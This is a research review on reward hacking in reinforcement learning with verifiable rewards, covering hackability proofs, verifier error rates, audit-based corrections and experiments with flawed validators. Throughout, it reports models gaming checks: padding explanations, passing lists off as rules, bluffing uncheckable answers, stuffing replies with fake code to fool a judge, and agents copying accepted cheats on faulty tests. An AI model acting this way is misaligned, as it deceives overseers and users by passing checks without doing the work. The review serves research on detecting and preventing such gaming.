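The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, the true and measured rewards are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher measured reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher measured reward than another but a lower true one.

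That second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a measured score of 0.5 and a true score of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the measured reward ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

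The argument is simplest for agents that can choose at random, at the start, which of two policies to follow. Consider mixtures of a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Any other policy ties with some mixture under J₁ and with some mixture under J₂. Suppose a policy ties with the mixture that follows the best policy 90 percent of the time under J₁, but with the 40 percent mixture under J₂. Then the 65 percent mixture is worse than that policy under J₁ and better under J₂, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The pair can avoid being hackable only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies the same way.

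Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the measured reward doesn't make useful unhackable rewards possible, but considering only a finite list of policies can. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the paper's corrected reward.

Under this strict definition, one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training never goes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Whether hacking occurs depends on how training moves through the policies.

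### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when training makes that move. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training a language model on a checker's verdicts. They divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected errors, and assume that the validator accepts every correct response. The reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the average reward is the acceptance rate.

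Suppose training changes the probabilities like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accepted error | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Rejected | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance (p) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Errors as a share of accepted responses (q) | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Reward rose from 0.40 to 0.70, while correctness fell by 0.05. Correctness equals p(1 − q), where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If q had stayed at 0.25, the higher acceptance rate would have added 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 to correctness, but the rise in q to 0.643 removed 0.70 × (0.643 − 0.25) = 0.275.

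At any moment in training, correctness falls if

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Moya and colleagues prove that training includes a period when reward rises while correctness falls if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. The proof applies to idealised training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, in which acceptance never falls.

### Two forces behind the growing share

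Let z be the logarithm of accepted errors divided by correct responses, so that z rises whenever q does. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then

growth rate of z = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

Moya and colleagues call the term with q "hack bias". Accepted errors receive reward like everything else the validator accepts, so they affect the weight updates in proportion to their share. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows as the errors become more common.

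They call the other term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change in weights that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, training the refund agent not to make unapproved payments of 240 might raise the probability of small payments faster than the probability of requests to the supervisor. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hack bias.

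In the simplest model, each kind of response has its own logit and shares no weights with the others. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the validator accepts. Starting from a share of 0.25, they would become less common relative to correct responses. The jump from 0.10 to 0.45 in the table therefore requires shared weights, which every language model has.

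Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulated task with shared weights, where the validator initially accepted two thirds of responses. When errors initially made up 10 percent of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout training. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start. They then kept the initial share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected responses to set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness fell early at +1, later at −1 and not at all at −3. Two validators with the same starting rates of acceptance and error can therefore affect correctness quite differently.

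### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that trainers can't rely on their logs to show when an agent passes the validator without reaching the goal, even if the logs include every prompt, response and verdict, as well as all the weights and gradients.

Two companies could have the same validator, the same claims and the same untrained agent, but different contracts. Company A's contracts promise customers 100 and Company B's promise 240, so every accepted payment of 100 is right at A and an accepted error at B. Neither the agent nor the trainer sees the contracts. If both trainings use the same random numbers, the agents make the same first proposal, the validators return the same verdict, and the weights change in the same way. The same holds at every later step, so the two training records are identical. Any alarm for accepted errors that is computed from the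 record will therefore sound at both companies or at neither, and will be wrong at one of them.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't tell us which ones. Suppose company C's contracts are the opposite of B's, so that every accepted response that is right at B is wrong at C, and vice versa, while their records still match. Any guess about a particular accepted response is then right at one company and wrong at the other, so anyone guessing from the records will be wrong at least half the time at one of them.

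No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses, because an update that reduces errors at B reduces correct responses at C. This limit applies even to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved, the probability of accepted errors stays within √(K ÷ 2) of its value under the reference policy. With a divergence of 0.02, that probability can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points.

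These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whichever responses are actually correct. A particular monitor may still succeed on a particular task, and outside knowledge can rule out one of the two worlds. For example, the refund agent's record contains the sum owed, so a trainer who trusts that field can compare it with the payment and spot the shortfall. The limits would still hold without the assumption of no false rejections, because allowing them only adds more possible worlds. The proofs do assume a fixed validator. They are short because a validator that gives two responses the same verdict provides no way to distinguish them, and collecting more verdicts from it won't help.

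### Correcting training with audits

In an audit, someone checks an accepted response against the real goal, as when an employee compares a refund with the contract. This can reveal rule violations that the validator missed and responses that followed the rules but didn't reach the goal.

Let g be the gradient of the probability that the validator accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, which the trainers estimate from audits. The plain correction subtracts λh from g, where λ sets its strength. When λ is 1, this is ordinary training on correctness, because the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. A stronger correction can also make correct responses less likely, because the same weights produce correct responses and accepted errors.

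Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of h that points along g:

correction = −λ × (h − (g·h ÷ |g|²) g)

At that moment, acceptance keeps growing at its old rate, so the correction raises the growth of correct responses by as much as it lowers the growth of accepted errors. Suppose acceptance is growing by 0.05 per step, with 0.03 coming from errors and 0.02 from correct responses. With a correction of 0.04, accepted errors shrink by 0.01 per step and correct responses grow by 0.06.

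The guarantee requires accurate audits that cover every accepted error the policy still produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward. Trainers can also audit at random, provided every accepted response has some chance of being audited. If they audit a quarter of accepted responses and count each error they find four times, the estimate of h is right on average, though noisier.

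In their language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to use a table to convert six digits into a twelve-digit answer. The validator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that passed the validator. Each run used 320 responses, and the results are averages over five runs on new prompts.

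| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Group-relative training | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With plain correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

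Without audits, the validator accepted almost every response even though the model failed almost completely at the goal. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, was enough to prevent this failure. The projection made little difference to the final result, but the model improved faster with it. After five rounds, correctness was 85.0 percent with the projection and 65.6 percent without it.

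The task favours the method. The researchers had first taught the model to copy the hint, so the error was common and easy for audits to find, and a program supplied perfect audit labels. A refund company would have to pay human auditors, who would make mistakes.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Many studies of imperfect validators flip verdicts at random. If a validator accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, a correct response earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

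J = 1 − a − b

When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, J is 0.7, so the learning signal keeps 70 percent of its strength before any rescaling. According to Gupta and Joshi, theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or on anything else about the response. Strictly speaking, the errors of a validator with fixed rules are all systematic, but their effect on training depends on whether the agent can cause them. The refund agent can't make a clerk forget to enter an approval, so the rejections this causes act much like noise. But it can choose to pay in instalments, and if the validator misses that violation, training will reinforce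 it.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors an agent can find and reproduce do more harm than their initial frequency suggests. But agents don't exploit every gap. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by C. Zhang in which incomplete tests accepted wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps.

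Whether a validator tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference are rarely wrong when they accept, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because of notation. Software tests tend to accept wrong code instead. For 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker found a patch that passed despite being known to be wrong. The refund validator is more like software tests, because it checks some conditions of a good result and not the result itself.

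### What false rejections cost

False rejections never reward bad behaviour directly. They mostly slow learning, because the agent gets no credit for some of its successes, but they can also lower the final result. In a comparison by Z. Xu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82, and one trained with the checker's false rejections repaired scored 54.46.

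Agents may also learn odd ways to avoid mistaken rejections. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. If a validator rejects every claim in one category and no such workaround exists, the agent can't learn about that category however long it trains, because it gets no useful signal.

False rejections do more damage when the validator also accepts a wrong answer to the same task. Suppose the supervisor approves a claim for 240 by telephone and nobody records the approval. Two attempts pay 240, which the validator rejects, and two pay 100, which it accepts. If the verdict is the only reward, the correct payments get an advantage of −1 and the underpayments get +1, so the agent learns to underpay.

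If the validator rejects some correct responses, training can make them rarer, and total correctness may drop even as accepted errors fall. Audits of accepted claims miss these wrongly rejected responses, so the company should also review a sample of the validator's rejections.

At the same value of J, wrongly accepted responses appear to harm training more than false rejections do. Rad and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained models to write programs with J at 0.3. The models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The gap between 16.0 and 14.6 is small, and the errors were random flips, which no agent can exploit.

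### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and reversed every verdict in some groups of attempts. With reversals in up to 20 percent of groups, the average score stayed within one point of the error-free score of 89.0. At 30 percent it was two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the plausible range at 20 percent ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

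Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if 20 percent of groups are reversed, the average signal keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size. Errors in single attempts, however, distort the comparison within the group. At an error rate of 10 percent, Plesner and colleagues found a best score of 86.4 when errors affected single attempts and 89.1 when they affected whole groups, though the first figure is based on only two runs.

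Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong reference answers makes models less accurate. Earlier researchers had reported that a model learned mathematics almost as well from reference answers that were supposedly all wrong as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers and found that at least 16 percent were correct. After they removed these, training on the wrong answers left accuracy 8 to 10 percent below training on correct ones. They also corrected 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, 62 percent of which had contained human errors. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

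Gupta and Joshi resolve most of this conflict by pointing out that the two papers study different errors. A random reversal probably won't recur when the same problem comes up again, but a wrong reference answer stays wrong. In the mathematics experiment, the wrong reference answers were also ones the model tended to give, so it could easily earn reward for its own mistakes.

Zhu and Kang's work applies better to a validator with fixed rules, because a program that misreads a field misreads it every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model such persistent blind spots. Tolerance for reward errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi review work in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0 on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30 percent. Of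 the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so the published results may overstate how much error other models can tolerate.

These figures don't apply directly to an agent that needs several approvals in a row, because a program or a mathematical answer usually gets one verdict. If a validator checked five steps and had an independent 20 percent chance of rejecting each correct one, only about a third of correct attempts would pass all five. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of validator error in agents that act over many steps. One small exception is Li and Shi's customer-service test, in which agents trained with a few false rejections never completed a task.

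## Experiments with agents trained against flawed validators

The experiments closest to filling this gap use simpler tasks than a refund claim. In the most informative ones, a model trains on the verdicts of a weakened validator, and an exact check scores the same attempts but does not affect training.

### Explaining an access decision

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules much like the refund agent's. Each rule set allows or blocks a tool call based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the target domain and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check every one.

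Their model receives a situation, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. It doesn't make tool calls, and nothing it does can break a rule, so the experiment shows how flawed validators affect explanations of rules, not whether an agent follows the rules.

The exact reward depends on which features an explanation cites. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. For the refund agent's blocked payment of 240, the minimal sufficient reason is that the amount exceeds 100 and the record shows no approval. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that appear in some minimal reason. Its recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that it covers. The score combines the two:

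score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An explanation that cites the amount, the missing approval, the identity check and the customer's city has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. (The reward also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of weakened validator and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The table gives the model's true quality after training, measured by its score under the exact reward on 96 situations from rule sets it hadn't trained on. Before training, it scored 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

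| Validator | Flaw | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores irrelevant features, by a different formula | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Random misreading, 5% | misreads each feature with this probability | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% | same | 0.678, 0.648 |
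| Random misreading, 30% | same | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | can't tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | a model picks out the cited features | 0.865 |

When the model was trained on the sufficiency check, the measured reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised quality to 0.871 on average. The model learned to pad its explanations under the sufficiency check, because citing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This was a compliant failure, since the rule didn't forbid irrelevant reasons. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and scored a perfect 1.00 on the check but 0.55 on the exact reward.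 The explanations didn't get longer, so a word limit wouldn't have exposed the padding.

The outcome-only check, by contrast, gave every explanation in the group the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, usually because they all stated the right decision. With so few updates, quality drifted down to 0.714.

Random misreading at 30 percent lowered quality about as much as the sufficiency check did, but it also lowered the measured reward, so the trainers could see that something was wrong. With the sufficiency check, the reported results were near-perfect while quality was falling.

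Validators with coarse categories or outdated rules did little harm. They often get the score wrong but usually rank explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends mostly on the ranking. The same flaws could be much more serious for an agent that takes actions. In one rule set, deleting a single rule changed the decision in 10 percent of all situations, and a blocking validator missing that rule could let forbidden calls through.

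### Predicting the damage before training

Without training anything, developers can measure how often a validator scores a worse answer above a better one. Arunkumar and colleagues call this the selection error. They wrote six kinds of template explanation, including a faithful one, one that cites every feature and one that states only the decision. They compared pairs of explanations under the weakened validator and under the exact reward, counting a tie as half an error. The refund validator accepts both the full refund and the underpayment, so that pair would count as half an error.

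On one rule set, the outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The sufficiency check had an error of 0.208, and random misreading at 5 percent had an error of 0.043. The audit also records whether a validator scores explanations too high or too low on average.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the quality lost, compared with training on the exact reward:

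loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

Here β is 1.81 for validators that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. In one run with the sufficiency check, the selection error on the training rules was 0.209 and 54.7 percent of steps had a signal. The formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. The outcome-only check had a much larger selection error than the sufficiency check but did less damage, because it changed the model in only 13 steps. A short trial run can estimate the share of steps that have a signal.

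They fitted the formula after these runs had finished, so the close agreement is weak evidence for it. A second implementation, with different software and two models, provided a fairer test. The sufficiency check lowered quality in all ten runs, in seven of them by more than twice the standard error. Validators that scored too high again did more damage for a given selection error. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and neither the number of trained weights, the numerical precision nor longer training explained the gap. The audit can therefore identify a validator that training is likely to exploit, but it can't predict how much quality will fall.

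An audit can also clear a validator that looks suspicious. The language-model judge's scores were too high at the start of training, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit the judge. But the audit found few ranking errors, and the judge did no measurable harm in the one training run.

The audit's findings depend on which answers its designers think to test. The audit found the weakness in the sufficiency check because the templates included padded explanations. An audit of the refund validator would miss the underpayment if nobody included an underpaid refund among the test answers.

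An overall quality score can also hide such a weakness. On five real access policies that none of the models had trained on, the model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score, 0.779, because it cited nearly every feature, but its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest of the six models. The differences in combined score were within the margin of error. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to train on real policies, but the task was too easy to show any damage. Even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps gave no training signal.

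### A list that passes for a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a puzzle about trains. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The validator checks only whether the answer gives each listed train the right label. A model can therefore pass without finding a rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

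The instructions asked for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' features, so a person following the instructions would reject the list. By that standard, the validator missed a violation.

Helff and colleagues tested for the shortcut by renaming every train and car while keeping their colours and other features. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of specific trains fails because their names have changed. They checked each answer against both the original and the renamed trains, and an answer that passes only the original check is a shortcut. The test needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

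On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 184 times, GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort 59 times, OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion parameters 7 times, and GPT-5 once. In some answers, the list was worded to look like a rule, for instance by saying a train is eastbound if it has any of several individually named cars. More reasoning made the shortcut more common. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took it 0 times at low effort, 32 at medium, and 84 at high.

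GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues say these models were not trained on validators' verdicts, and they attribute the difference to that. This explanation is uncertain because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo-3 models that did train on verdicts never took the shortcut either. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than the larger of those two models, took it 13 times in total.

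A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed puzzles. With the original check, the measured reward and the reward on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, then separated. By the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The reward on renamed puzzles levelled off instead of falling, so the shortcut stopped the model from improving but didn't undo what it had learned. In the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run for each check.

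Renaming detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A list that identified each train by its exact combination of features would pass both checks. Renaming customers wouldn't expose an underpayment, because paying 100 passes the validator whatever the customer is called.

Whether a model learns a shortcut during training depends on how often it already produces the shortcut and how reliably the validator rewards it. Gupta and Joshi summarise arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the validator accepted correct answers but also any answer containing a chosen trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct validator. With the opening "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

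Occasional use of a trusted check helped only partly. With a trusted check every ten steps, models that would have levelled off kept improving, though more slowly. Preventing a collapse required a check every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

### When one answer needs no proof

A test can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so "no bug" is the harder answer to check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards both answers anyway.

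Their model reads a program and calls it either correct or buggy. "Correct" earns b without a check, whereas "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is what they call a bluff, and it always earns b. If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt is worth p × r on average. The basic prediction is that honest answers survive training if

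p × r ÷ b > 1

Suppose the refund agent earns a reward of 0.5 for closing a claim as "nothing owed", which nobody checks, and 1 for a payment that passes. If 40 percent of its payments pass, trying to pay earns 0.4 on average, so training favours closing the claim. If 60 percent pass, training favours paying.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven combinations of model and task. Their main task was to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded unproved claims that the statement follows, so these claims played the same role as calling a program correct. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as answering honestly in at most 20 percent of the cases where a bluff was possible.

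Some runs with a ratio just below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model improved as it trained. To isolate this effect, the experiment compared the validator with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers in all four validator runs fell at first, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. All four lottery runs collapsed. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the validator's increased as the model improved.

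The simple ratio ignores the programs that really are correct. On these, training rightly strengthens the answer "correct", and some of the effect spills over onto buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this pull, so that each training step favours honesty only if

p̃ × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards cases on which the model still gives both answers. The pull weakens as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. Runs with a ratio slightly above 1 can therefore move towards bluffing before they recover.

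Raising the reward for finding bugs also makes the model call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, two code models recognized about as many correct programs as before training. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs they recognized fell from 80 to 45 percent in one model and from 74 to 52 percent in the other.

One remedy is to start with a generous reward and reduce it later. On the harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with a valid proof, which raised the model's success rate from 66 to 77 percent. They then switched to a reward whose ratio was 0.92 at the original success rate. In three runs, 78 to 82 percent of the model's final answers were honest, compared with 20 to 47 percent for models trained on the second reward from the start.

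Paying only for proved answers also prevented collapse, but that works only if both answers have a checkable proof.

Training changed the collapsed models' answers, but their internal activations still held the information needed to answer correctly. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. After ten models had collapsed on the easier logic task, the same classifier still ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

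The exact threshold depends on the training formula. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by the group's standard deviation. On one of their models, including it would move the threshold to r = b.

### Writing constraints that crowd out the request

Many writing instructions include a condition that a short program can check, such as a word limit. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues trained models on such checks in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). The reward depended on whether the text met the conditions, not on whether it did what the user asked.

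An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, a standard test of checkable conditions, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on a new test of conditions it hadn't trained on. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed little.

Pyatkin and colleagues say that the trained models tend to prioritize the condition over the request. Their example is a recipe for tiramisu that may use no word more than once. Many models write a usable recipe but repeat some words, whereas the trained models tend to obey the word rule at the recipe's expense. This resembles the refund agent's underpayment, because the text can pass every check and still be useless to the person who requested it. But Pyatkin and colleagues don't count how often this happens, and they note the same tendency in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,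 which they hadn't trained. The drop on AlpacaEval is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

They suggest adding a reward from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. *VerIF* (2025), which combines code checks with a language-model judge, supports using a second signal. Training without the judge lowered the score on CFBench, another instruction-following test, from 72 to 59, and the score on IFEval from 84.5 to 74.7. Training without the code checks left CFBench at 70 to 73. Part of the loss without the judge probably occurred simply because removing it also removes the reward for conditions that code can't check, such as style.

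### Testing a validator with generated mistakes

Software engineers often find bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to validators before any training. A program generated wrong answers of known kinds, ran them through a weak and a strict validator, and recorded every case that only the weak one accepted.

One test used 500 wrong tool calls for scheduling events, sending emails and searching. Ray started with a validator that checked only whether the required fields were present, then added one check at a time.

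| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87% |
| Tool name is correct | 75% |
| Argument values are correct | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| Output contains exactly one call and nothing else | 0% |

The largest improvement came from checking values as well as their presence. The refund validator that detects an identity check but doesn't read its result is checking only for presence, and fuzzing would find this mistake quickly.

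The final zero applies only to the mistakes that Ray generated. All 500 calls were wrong, so the test couldn't detect false rejections, and a validator that rejected everything would also have scored zero. Ray ran into this problem in a smaller test, where jsonschema, an existing library, rejected all 80 wrong calls only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Ray did not train a language model either, but used a simple search over fixed templates. In 98 of 100 trials, the search took at most two tries to find a wrong tool call that the weak validator accepted. On arithmetic problems, a similar search reached an average reward of 0.967 while only 15 percent of its answers were correct. These results show that the mistakes were easy to find when the templates already contained them, but they don't show how soon a language model would discover them.

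Fuzzing needs a reference that defines what counts as an error. If the strict refund validator also doesn't check the sum owed, both versions accept the underpayment, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Another precaution is to attack the validator deliberately, as Zeng, Liu and Lin did before releasing the benchmark for coding agents described in *Multi-step SWE* (2026). Some early validators let the submitted code change its own score or read the expected results. Zeng and colleagues moved the scores and expected results out of the code's reach and mostly judged each program by what it did when run. They didn't train agents against the repaired validators.

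According to Gupta and Joshi, such repairs cut exploits in another tool-use benchmark from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering task success. Only seven studies in their review tested defences against exploitable errors during training, and each covered one task or a few models. In C. Zhang's study of incomplete software tests, checking 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward given to wrong code.

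### Checking what the agent changed

A validator can compare the changes an agent makes with the changes the task requires, and ignore what the agent says about them. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built such a validator for agents that use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. It checks every action that changes something against a reference list and doesn't limit how much the agent reads. Fixed code compares exact details such as message identifiers, and a language-model judge compares free text.

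On 450 attempts labelled by people, the validator accepted 95 percent of the correct attempts, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct. When a language model judged the whole list of actions by itself, only 53 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct.

An agent trained on an early version of this validator still learned to exploit it. In search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user an answer, so the verdict depended heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with text that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them even though they contained no useful information. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this in later training.

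The failed component was a language model, so the incident isn't evidence that agents can fool fixed rules in the same way. But it shows that fixed checks elsewhere in a validator don't protect a task whose result depends on a judge.

Froger and colleagues had also tested the validator on correct attempts that they altered in known ways. They note that such tests catch only behaviour the designers anticipated. The reference list can cause false rejections too. If it specifies one app for sending a message and the agent uses another, the validator rejects the attempt even if the message arrives.

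### Cheating that spreads without training

An agent can also learn from other agents' work how to get around a validator. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so any influence came from the text they read.

The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass it. The test therefore wrongly rejected every correct program and accepted code written this way.

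Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out.

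Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid offers two compatible explanations. The agents may take acceptance as permission, and the record also shows them a method that passes the test. A rejection removes the permission, but the agents can still see the method. A company that shares rejection logs between agents might therefore do better to state which rule an action broke than to show the full action, although Vaid didn't test this.

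Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when they came early. In one experiment, a cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

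Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the second problem came with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, so most of the effect was lost without the earlier conversation.
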